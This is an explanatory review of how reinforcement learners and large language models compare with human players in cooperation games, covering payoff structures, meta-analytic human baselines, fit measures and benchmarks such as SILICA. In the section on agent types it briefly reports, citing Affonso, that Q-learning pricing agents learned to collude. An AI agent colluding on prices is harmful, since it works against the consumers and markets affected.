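# How learning agents compare with people in experiments on cooperation

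## The games, the human results and the agents

In experiments on cooperation, volunteers play simple games for money. Each player's earnings depend on everyone's choices, and the rules set private gain against the gain of the pair or group. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have used such games to measure how often people cooperate, how much they share and how much they will pay to punish someone who treats them badly. More recently, researchers have tested artificial agents in the same games, using the human results as the standard of comparison. Some of these agents are programs that learn from rewards. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions.

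Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the ultimatum game. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) gives practical reasons for using such classical games: they have known mathematical solutions, a lot of existing human data, and rules short and exact enough to put into plain language.

### The prisoner's dilemma

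Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are common in work on LLMs. Bin Tareaf (2026) used them in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, and Affonso (2026) used them in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The first number in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the partner's.

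| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because it earns more in either case, defection is a dominant strategy. Two selfish and rational players will therefore both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone.

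The numbers can vary as long as their order stays the same. T is the temptation payoff (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker's" payoff (0). In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) required every game they ran to meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection dominant. The second, 2R > T + S, makes mutual cooperation yield the largest total, which here is 6, compared with 5 when one player exploits the other. Without the second condition, two partners who met repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

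### The public goods game

Lim and Yu (2015), in *Aging and wisdom*, describe the public goods game as a prisoner's dilemma for several players. The choice is also a matter of degree. In the standard version four players each start with 20 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them gave. Every point in the pool thus returns 0.4 points to each member, a quantity known as the marginal per-capita return. A player who contributes c points earns

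20 − c + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

| Contributions | Earnings |
|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 each |
| Nobody gives anything | 20 each |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 44 for the free rider, 24 for each contributor |
| One gives 20, three give nothing | 8 for the lone contributor, 28 for each of the others |

A player who contributes a point gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. The loss is the same whatever the others do, so a selfish player contributes nothing. With four players, individual and group interests conflict whenever the marginal per-capita return is above one quarter and below one. At a quarter or less, the group gains nothing from contributions, and at one or more, even a selfish player has no reason to withhold them.

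The sums at stake are usually small. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used these same rules with male students in Germany and paid five euro cents per point. Each player earned €1.60 if everyone cooperated fully, while a player who free rode on three full contributors earned €2.20.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a fixed sum, here a "pie" of 100 points. The proposer moves first and offers some part of the pie to the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the pie as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A selfish responder prefers one point to none and so accepts any positive offer. The responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest offer he or she will take, is therefore 1. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 99.

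Other outcomes are also Nash equilibria. If the responder plans to refuse any offer below 40, the proposer does best to offer 40, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists set such equilibria aside because they rest on an empty threat. A selfish responder offered 30 would take it. But a proposer who expects people to refuse low offers may still offer 40 purely out of self-interest, whereas contributing to a public good in a game played once is certain to cost the giver money. The responder's refusal is a clearer departure from selfishness than the proposer's offer, because the responder always gives up money by refusing.

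### One round, many rounds, and an unknown number of rounds

A one-shot game is played once with a given partner. Many experiments collect several one-shot decisions from each person by changing partners between rounds, a procedure called random matching. In a finitely repeated game, the same partners play a number of rounds that both know in advance. In an indefinitely repeated game, a random draw after each round determines whether they play another. The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that they do. A supergame is one complete repeated game with one partner.

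For finitely repeated games, the selfish prediction follows from backward induction. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players never cooperate. In a ten-round public goods game, it implies that players contribute nothing in any round.

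The argument holds only if each player is selfish and is sure that the other is selfish and reasons in the same way. If the partner might return cooperation for cooperation, even a selfish player can profit from cooperating early and defecting near the end. Affonso traces this idea to a model by the economist David Kreps and colleagues. Human play does not fit the simple prediction well. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-examined earlier experiments and found that the payoffs and length of the game affect how people begin, although backward induction gives the same answer whatever the payoffs and length.

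An unknown end changes the prediction, because backward induction has to start from a known last round. With δ = 0.9, a supergame lasts ten rounds on average, but players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose both players follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good". Keeping to the rule earns 3 in every round, an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule earns at least as much as defecting when δ is one half or more. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium among entirely selfish players, though constant defection is still one too. A high cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of unselfishness when the game has an unknown end, and much stronger evidence when the game is one-shot.

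People and LLMs may also respond differently to playing against the same opponent throughout. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which compared the two over 100 rounds, reports that people cooperated more with a fixed opponent than with opponents who changed, while the LLMs on the whole cooperated slightly less.

### How researchers run the experiments

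Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a typical laboratory session. They recruited 97 students at the University of Potsdam and seated them, 12 to 18 at a time, at randomly assigned computers with blinds between the screens. The students could not talk, and the instructions called cooperation "decision A" and defection "decision B". Mutual cooperation paid 75 cents each and mutual defection 30; a lone defector received 85 cents and the partner 25. Each student made one decision that applied to ten encounters with different people in the room, did not learn what those people had chosen, and collected the earnings in private. Earnings averaged about €6, plus €4 for turning up.

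Playing for real money gives participants a reason to defect, because cooperating costs them some of it. Anonymity removes the fear of facing an angry partner afterwards, and any benefit that cooperating might bring to one's reputation. Neutral labels avoid words such as "defect", which could suggest what a decent person would do. Gächter and colleagues also varied at random whether "A" or "B" was the cooperative option, and required participants to answer eight questions about the payoffs of each game correctly before they could choose.

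Most of the participants in this literature have been students. Lim and Yu were able to obtain 119 of the prisoner's dilemma studies covered by four meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments), and 108 of them used student samples. The other eleven either did not report ages or had participants with a mean age below 37. Lim and Yu found no study of how older people play the game. The German experiment with the five-cent points had an even narrower sample of 182 healthy, non-smoking men with a mean age of 22.

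Some experiments have recruited people other than students. Around the turn of the century a team of anthropologists and economists took the games to small-scale societies, including groups that live by foraging, herding or small farming. They ran the ultimatum game at every site and the public goods and dictator games at some. (In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse.) Behaviour varied far more between these societies than it had among students, and the differences were associated with how people dealt with one another in daily life. More recently Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, where groups of five decided over ten rounds how much to contribute, up to 12 lempiras. Online labour markets have also widened the pool, but with some loss of control. When Gächter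 and colleagues ran the same games with Nottingham students and with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 2% of the students dropped out partway, compared with 24% of the workers.

### The human averages

A human baseline is the published human result that researchers compare an agent with. It can come from a single experiment, but for their main comparisons researchers usually use one from a meta-analysis.

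The main meta-analysis of the prisoner's dilemma is Mengel's (2018) *Risk and Temptation*, which covers 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants. In a summary for the LSE, Mengel describes the material as 96 different games played in six countries. The meta-analytic figure that writers on LLMs quote most often is a cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot games. Affonso cites it, and Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, compare it with the roughly 65% they obtained from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Mengel studied why the rates differ so much between games and found that the payoffs explained the differences.

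That variation makes 37% a weak standard on its own. Gächter and colleagues re-examined the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with random matching. Seven did not satisfy T > R > P > S, and only 36 satisfied the second condition as well, so an average over the whole set includes games that are not strictly prisoner's dilemmas. The rate varied even in their own experiments, which used uniform procedures. Across eight games, the Nottingham students cooperated 37% of the time, matching the customary figure, but the rate ranged from 28% to 49% depending on the game. The online workers averaged 49% on the same games.

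Payoffs explain only part of the spread in human results. Heuer and Orland took their payoffs from an earlier experiment in which 55% of choices were cooperative. Among their own students, 75% cooperated when they had to choose A or B for all ten encounters. GPT-3.5's 65% lies between these two human results for the same payoffs. Because of this variation, Bin Tareaf compares LLMs with the range of average human rates across studies rather than with a single rate.

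The standard source on public goods games is Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), which screened 349 candidate studies and kept 27, with 711 groups of participants. Lim and Yu give the average contribution in these studies as 37.7% of the endowment. In the game with 20 points, that would be about 7.5 points each and would leave every player with 24.5, compared with 20 if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. The figures of 37% and 37.7% are close only by coincidence, since the first is a share of yes-or-no decisions and the second a share of money. A group can average 37.7% with everyone giving a little or with a few people giving everything. The average also covers all rounds, although people typically start near half of their endowment and give less as the game goes on. Zelmer found higher contributions where the marginal per-capita return was higher,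 where participants could communicate and where groups stayed together, and lower contributions among experienced participants.

The ultimatum game has the most settled averages. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the pie and responders rejected 16% of offers, far from the selfish prediction of minimal offers and no rejections. When the pie was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer offers. The rejection rate needs care as a baseline because it depends on the offers made. For example, responders who would refuse anything under 30% of the pie will reject nothing if every offer is 40%.

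### Three kinds of agent

The oldest kind of agent in this field is a learning model with a few adjustable parameters. In a simple version the model keeps a value Q for each action and corrects it after every round by a fraction α of the surprise:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff received − old Q).

A second parameter, β, sets how strongly the values govern choice. With two actions, the probability of defecting is 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_D − Q_C))), where Q_D and Q_C are the values of defecting and cooperating. For example, with α at 0.1, β at 2 and both values at 2, the model is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it defects and earns 5, the value of defecting rises to 2.3, and the probability of defecting next time rises from 50% to about 65%. Researchers choose α and β so that the model's sequence of choices matches people's as closely as possible, and the fitted model serves as a simple hypothesis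 about how people learn.

Agents trained on reward can use almost the same equation for a different purpose. In Q-learning, the agent stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it using both the payoff just received and the rewards it can expect later. If the situation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is what the two players did in the previous round, there are four situations and two actions, so the agent consists of eight numbers. Larger agents replace the table of values with a neural network. The designer sets the learning rule and the reward and lets the agent play, often for many thousands of rounds against copies of itself. Training can be done without human data, in which case any resemblance to human play has to come from the reward, the learning rule and the opponents. Such agents can learn social behaviour that nobody programmed. Affonso cites work on pricing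 in which Q-learning agents learned to collude.

LLMs receive the game as text. Affonso prompts the model for each choice with the payoffs, the number of rounds and the moves so far, using arbitrary letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, do not change during the game, so anything it appears to learn between rounds has to come from the history in the prompt. The model is not paid for its points, whereas students in Potsdam received cash. Small differences in procedure can also separate LLM studies from human ones and from each other. Brookins and DeBacker instructed the model to pretend to be a human and to give no reasons. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 28% of the replies still contained no clear choice, which a laboratory screen with two buttons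 does not allow.

### Why compare them with people

The first use of the comparison is to explain human learning. If a model with two or three parameters reproduces the way contributions fall or cooperation spreads, its learning rule is a candidate explanation of how people learn. The agent is a tool for explaining the human data, so an agent that played better than people would be a failure.

A newer aim is to use LLMs in place of human participants. According to Lu and colleagues, simulated experiments cost less, allow tighter control, are easier to repeat, avoid some of the ethical problems of research on people, and suit questions about communication because the agents use language. A researcher could try out fifty versions of a public goods game before paying anyone to play it. These benefits depend on the LLMs behaving like the people they replace, including in versions of the game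 that nobody has yet run with humans. After testing twelve models, Bin Tareaf concluded that LLM societies can so far support only exploratory claims.

Other researchers want to judge agents that will act for people. Affonso notes that LLMs already make purchases and negotiate for users, so their tendency to cooperate or defect affects what users end up with. In Affonso's tests of 25 models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with the usual figure for people near the middle. Here the human average is a point of reference rather than a target, because a user might reasonably want an agent that keeps agreements more reliably than the average student does, or one that is harder to exploit.

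## What it means for an agent to match human behaviour

An agent can cooperate as often as people do and still play differently. Whether this matters depends on what the agent is used for. An agent that models human learning has to move from one choice to the next as people do, and one that replaces human participants has to react to a new version of the game as people would. For an agent that acts on someone's behalf, matching people's average rate of cooperation may be enough.

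### Five levels of match

Researchers can compare agents with people on five aspects of behaviour. The average is the cooperation rate, or the mean contribution, over the whole experiment. The path is how that average changes from round to round. The spread is how much individuals differ from one another. The rule is how a player's choice depends on earlier play, such as the chance that a player cooperates after a partner has defected. The response is how behaviour changes when the experimenter alters a condition, such as the payoffs or the partners.

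Three invented populations show how little the average settles. Each has 100 players, plays ten rounds and cooperates 40% of the time.

| Population | Path | Spread between players | What predicts a player's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed types: 40 always cooperate, 60 never do | Flat at 40% | 0% or 100%, nobody in between | The player's last choice |
| Coin tossers: everyone cooperates with a 40% chance each round | Flat at 40% | Most players between 20% and 60% | Nothing |
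| Quitters: everyone cooperates for four rounds, then defects | 100%, then 0% | None | The round number |

The fixed types and the coin tossers have the same average cooperation rate and the same path of cooperation over time, but nothing else in common. The table also gives no way to predict what any of these players would do if the temptation payoff doubled.

An agent can match how people respond to a change in conditions without matching their average rate of cooperation. Suppose people cooperate 30% of the time with changing partners and 50% with a fixed one. An agent that cooperates 70% and 90% of the time cooperates too often in both conditions but reproduces the increase of 20 percentage points exactly. An agent that cooperates 40% of the time in both conditions matches people's average across the two but shows no effect of having a fixed partner.

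In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not respond to the conditions of a cooperation game as people did. They copied a human experiment in which players sit on a ring with two, four or six neighbours each, and varied how much cooperation benefits a neighbour relative to its cost. People sustained cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, but GPT-3.5's cooperation rate stayed near 50% whatever the ratio and number of neighbours. People also cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with randomly changing partners, while GPT-4 did the opposite.

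Many studies have compared only outcomes. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations built on LLMs and found that researchers often relied on whether the results looked plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes more demanding tests for strategic games, which cover how choices depend on conditions, how they are distributed, how earlier rounds influence later ones, and whether behaviour stays the same when the instructions are paraphrased.

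### Squared error, Wasserstein distance and equivalence

Squared error is a common score for fitted learning models. It is the mean squared difference between each prediction and what the player did. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, predicting cooperation with probability p gives an error of (1 − p)² when the player cooperates and p² when the player defects. For players who cooperate in 37% of decisions, three simple predictions score as follows.

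| Prediction for every decision | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Certain defection (p = 0) | 0.370 |
| An even chance (p = 0.5) | 0.250 |
| The players' true average (p = 0.37) | 0.233 |

Predicting certain defection is right 63% of the time but scores worst, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily. To improve on 0.233, a model has to identify the players or rounds in which cooperation is more or less likely. For a path of cooperation rates, researchers often take the square root of the mean squared error, which returns it to the original units. A root mean squared error of 0.10 means that the simulated cooperation rate typically differs from the human rate by about ten percentage points.

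Researchers should measure a model's prediction error out of sample, by fitting its parameters to some of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. Otherwise the more flexible model will nearly always have the lower error. In the extreme case, a program that stores every choice in a dataset has zero error on that dataset but cannot predict the next player's choices. With LLMs it is harder to be sure that the test data are new, because the training text may include the published experiment.

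To compare spreads, researchers can use the Wasserstein distance. With equal numbers of people and agents, they rank each group from least to most cooperative, compare the two players at each rank, and average the gaps:

W = (1/N) × the sum over ranks k of |person's rate at rank k − agent's rate at rank k|.

If five people cooperate 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and five agents all cooperate 40% of the time, the two averages are identical. But the gaps are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 points, so the distance, which is the average gap, is 24 points. Five agents with rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% have the same spread as the people, and their distance of 10 points is due entirely to their higher average. The distance is never smaller than the gap between the averages, so interpreting it requires knowing the averages too.

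An equivalence test addresses the average. An ordinary significance test cannot establish a match, because a small or noisy experiment may fail to detect even a large difference. For an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. This is the approach Bin Tareaf takes in a benchmark called SILICA. In its public goods game, groups of agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, contributed on average 0.55 of their endowment in the first round. The standard deviation over 30 runs was 0.10. The human figure is 0.50, and the margin is 0.10, or two points out of 20. Treating the human figure as exact, the calculation is:

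- difference = 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05
- standard error = 0.10 / √30 = 0.018
- 90% confidence interval = 0.05 ± 1.70 × 0.018, or 0.019 to 0.081

The interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, so the model passes. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each edge of the margin. The interval also excludes zero, so the model would differ significantly from people in an ordinary test. Both results are correct because the model gives slightly more than people do, but by less than the margin.

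With only five runs and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would stretch from −0.045 to 0.145. An ordinary test would then show no significant difference, and the model would fail the equivalence test for lack of evidence. It would also fail with 30 runs if the margin were 0.05. The margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, so it helps that Bin Tareaf deposited the margins publicly about three hours before the first run.

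The test also doesn't measure the spread between players. The standard deviation of 0.10 is between runs, and each run's value is an average over four agents. If every agent gave exactly 11 points in every run, the model would pass comfortably, even though no human group behaves like that.

### SILICA's table of levels

SILICA has five sets of games, and Bin Tareaf compares each with published human results. The prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The human results used for comparison are average cooperation rates, which range from 0.20 to 0.50 across studies. The public goods game is the standard four-player version, also played over ten rounds. Another set consists of one-shot bargaining games, including the ultimatum game. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly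 one point less than the other gets 20 extra points. In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to settle on one name from a list of ten.

Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and each copy saw the last five rounds of play. Most models completed 30 runs of each repeated game and six runs of 50 games for each one-shot game. Further versions of the games changed the wording or the payoffs to test whether a result was robust and whether a model was reproducing a memorised experiment.

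The table gives averages under the standard wording. Figures in bold passed the equivalence test, with a margin of 0.10 for contributions and 0.05 for offers. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution of requests in the 11–20 game, as a share of the game's nine-point range.

| Player | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | First-round contribution | Ultimatum offer | Distance, 11–20 game |
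|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | **0.57** | **0.40** | 0.224 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | **0.40** | 0.60 | 0.166 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.07 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.00 | **0.50** | 0.22 | 0.284 |
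| Phi3-mini | 0.83 | **0.53** | 0.49 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | **0.54** | 0.51 | 0.218 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.94 | **0.55** | 0.47 | 0.171 |
| R1-7B | 0.73 | – | 0.20 | – |

First-round contributions were the only measure on which models matched people. Eight of the eleven models with enough data passed, although Qwen2.5-7B was right at the edge of the margin, and none of the eight still matched people in round ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model fell in the human range. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and two in 7% or less.

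Models that matched people in one game did not always match them in another. Qwen2.5-14B was the only model that passed the test of matching people on both contributions and offers, but it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-32B came closest to people in the 11–20 game, where its requests differed from theirs by about half a point on average (0.062 × 9), but its contributions and cooperation rate were both far from theirs.

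A much simpler agent did reach the human range. Bin Tareaf also ran a learning model that the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, in which each payoff strengthens the tendency to repeat the action that earned it. This learner cooperated in 42% of rounds. The result counts against the idea that more sophisticated agents must behave more like people, but it's weak evidence that people learn in this way. The range is wide, and a learner with no initial preference between the two actions starts at the top of it, cooperating 50% of the time. It then stays in the range because it drifts only slowly towards defection. In the public goods game, the same learner's contributions fell by only 0.03 over ten rounds, far less than people's do.

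Bin Tareaf grades findings on a three-level scale. A finding is exploratory if it appears in at least one model. It is robust if it also holds under rewording in at least three families of models and does not reverse when the payoffs change. The top grade also requires that the finding be equivalent to the human result and that the transcripts be consistent with the human mechanism. Only the formation of a shared name in the naming game was graded robust, and no finding reached the top grade. All twelve models are small, and the only reasoning model among them is a distilled version, so the table does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would play.

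### People and LLMs on the same network

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people on all five levels, using a single human experiment from 2012. The experiment placed volunteers on two networks, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and a heterogeneous network of 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. In each round, every player chose green to cooperate or brown to defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. People cooperated at similar levels on both networks, although theorists had expected the heterogeneous one to promote cooperation.

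Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 points each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. A player whose neighbour defected earned nothing. Against a defector, defecting was therefore no better than cooperating, so the game is not quite a strict prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers put an LLM agent at every position in the same networks. Using instructions based on the originals, they told each agent to maximise its own points and described its neighbours as human, without specifying the number of rounds. According to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, describing the neighbours as human affected behaviour substantially. After each round, each agent learned its neighbours' choices and earnings. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round, in the same sequence as in the human experiment.

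Nine open-weight models gave very different results on the lattice. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Two versions of Llama 3.1 with modified alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and safe, behaved differently from the originals. A version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and the researchers used it for all the later work. Its good overall fit is partly due to selection, because they chose it from the nine models using the same human data. The finer comparisons are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them to choose the model.

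Llama 4 reproduced the general pattern of human cooperation, which fell in the early rounds and then stabilised at similar levels on the two networks. The root mean squared error was 0.098 on the lattice and 0.107 on the heterogeneous network, or about ten percentage points per round. The correlation between the human and simulated series was 0.61 on the lattice and 0.62 on the heterogeneous network. It dropped to 0.28 and 0.15 for changes from one round to the next, so the agents largely missed the smaller movements.

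The next table compares individuals. A player's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which they cooperated, and the standard deviation of these rates is in brackets. The last two columns give Wasserstein distances from the human distribution.

| Network and neighbours | People | LLM agents | Distance, LLM agents | Distance, coin tossers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) | 0.101 | 0.085 |
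| Lattice, changing | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Heterogeneous, changing | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) | 0.109 | 0.126 |

On the fixed lattice, people's cooperation rates varied more than twice as much as the agents'. Qwen3 32B also produced a narrow spread, as did Llama 4 when the researchers varied its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The exception is the fixed heterogeneous network, where the agents cooperated less than people but differed from one another about as much. The distance there, 0.091, is no larger than the gap between the averages.

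The coin tossers are a null model with no social behaviour. Each cooperates at random every round, with a probability equal to the human average for that network. They came closer to the human distribution than the LLM agents did in three of the four conditions. The comparison somewhat favours the coin tossers, because they start with the correct average, which the LLM agents had to find. Even so, an LLM that adds realistic individual differences ought to match the human distribution more closely than they do.

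Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that independent choices around a common average could largely explain the human variation in the lattice experiment, but their evidence doesn't support this. They base the conclusion on a test in which they replaced a fifth of the LLM agents with random players and the distance fell to 0.081, close to the coins' 0.085. If people behaved like identical coins, however, the coins' distance would be close to zero. Over 50 rounds, for example, coins with a 37% chance of cooperating would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, similar to the LLM agents' 0.069 and far below people's 0.170. The similar distances mean only that the coins and the mixed population are about equally far from the human distribution.

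The agents differed from people more in how they responded to their neighbours than in how often they cooperated on average. In the human data, the chance of cooperating changed roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line was different for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. The agents also responded to their neighbours, but often more steeply and not in a straight line. On the lattice, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. For agents that had just cooperated, the predicted chance of cooperating again differed from the human one by 0.397, a large error on a scale from zero to one. Twenty repetitions gave much the same curves.

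When their neighbours changed every round, people cooperated less, by about eight percentage points on each network. The LLM agents cooperated five points less on the lattice but five points more on the heterogeneous network. Using the agents to predict the effect of stable relationships would therefore have given the wrong direction on the heterogeneous network.

The random players reveal another problem with the measures. The researchers added them because some of the original volunteers may have played without a stable strategy. Each random player cooperated half the time, and the researchers varied the share of these players on the lattice.

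| Random players | Path error | Distance between spreads | Rule error after cooperating | Rule error after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.397 | 0.237 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.137 |
| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.181 |

A population in which most players decide by coin toss matches human behaviour better on every measure than a population made up only of LLM agents. The random players raise an average that was too low, and mixing them with LLM agents creates two kinds of player, which widens the spread. Neither effect requires any agent to decide as a person does. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do not offer the mixture as a correction, and they point out that it leaves a mismatch in the rules players follow. Even with 60% random players, the error after defection remains at 0.137.

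### The behavioural Turing test

An earlier approach borrowed from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Mei, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to choices in games in *A Turing Test* (2023), published in *PNAS* in 2024. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each role in six games 30 times. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments.

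The test compares one choice by the chatbot with one choice by a randomly drawn person. The choice that is more common among people counts as more human and wins. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won 45% of the time, tied 24% and lost 31%, so it passed. GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%. GPT-4 failed most clearly in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated 92% of the time in the first round, compared with 45% for people.

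A program can pass this test without matching people. Because 55% of people defected in the first round, the test counts defection as the more human choice. A program that always defects would tie whenever the person defects and win whenever the person cooperates. A perfect imitator, which cooperates 45% of the time as people do, would win 25% of comparisons, tie half and lose 25%. A program that never cooperates therefore scores higher than an exact copy of the human population. Mei and colleagues recognised this in a footnote, noting that a judge who also knew the chatbot's habits would always identify a program that repeats the most common human choice.

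They also argued that a narrow spread is not necessarily a fault. The human data contain roughly one decision per person, so their spread reflects differences between people, whereas the chatbot's 30 answers all come from one system. One person asked 30 times might be just as consistent. This is a fair defence of a chatbot as a single player, but it does not help a researcher who wants 30 copies of the chatbot to stand in for 30 people. GPT-4 offered an equal split every time as proposer in the ultimatum game, and neither chatbot ever kept everything in the dictator game, though many people did.

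*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, tested five families of chatbots from that year. It added Wasserstein distances to measure, separately from the Turing test, how far each model's distribution of choices was from people's. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate in the Turing test, 46%, but the second-largest distance from people among the five leading models. Three of those five cooperated in all 50 of their prisoner's dilemmas. Of all the versions tested, an old release of GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution, probably because its answers were more varied.

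LLMs have since passed the conversational test as well. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges who talked to a person and a machine at the same time did no better than chance at identifying the machine when it was one of three suitably prompted systems. That result concerns how convincingly a machine can imitate one person in a short exchange. Like the test with games, it does not show that a population of such machines would be realistic, because they might all behave alike.

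### Which human result to compare with

Each of these measures needs a human baseline, and a poorly chosen one can create a false match or hide a real one. In the networked experiment, LLM agents on the lattice with fixed neighbours cooperated 29.1% of the time, while people in the same condition cooperated 36.8% of the time. People whose neighbours changed every round cooperated 29.2% of the time, so a researcher who mistakenly used that figure as the baseline would have reported an almost perfect match.

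Much of the literature makes this kind of error easy. Teo compiled fifteen studies comparing LLMs with people in strategic games and found that the human baselines came from various sources, seldom from people playing in the same experiment. This is one reason Teo considers a meta-analysis of the gaps between LLMs and people premature. SILICA's range of 0.20 to 0.50 has a related weakness, since it summarises human studies of many designs, while the agents all play ten rounds with the same partner. Individual human experiments have produced average cooperation rates from about 5% to 97%. A model that cooperates 95% of the time is outside the usual range, but people have cooperated that much under some conditions.

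The length of the game affects which payoffs matter. Mengel distinguishes risk, the percentage a player loses by cooperating with a defector, from temptation, the percentage a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. In the meta-analysis, risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and temptation best explained those between finitely repeated games. The Potsdam students in Heuer and Orland's one-shot game would have lost only 5 of 30 cents by cooperating with a defector, whereas a player with SILICA's payoffs would lose the only point available. The students' 75% cooperation rate would therefore be a poor standard for SILICA's agents even if both games had the same number of rounds.

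Adjusting a human average for differences in payoffs is risky because researchers disagree about their effects. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) describes an experiment that varied the features of one-shot games independently. Temptation had the largest effect, and risk had no significant effect. Such an experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison between studies that differ in many other ways, though it covers far fewer games. Until the disagreement is settled, it is safer to use human data from games with the same payoffs.

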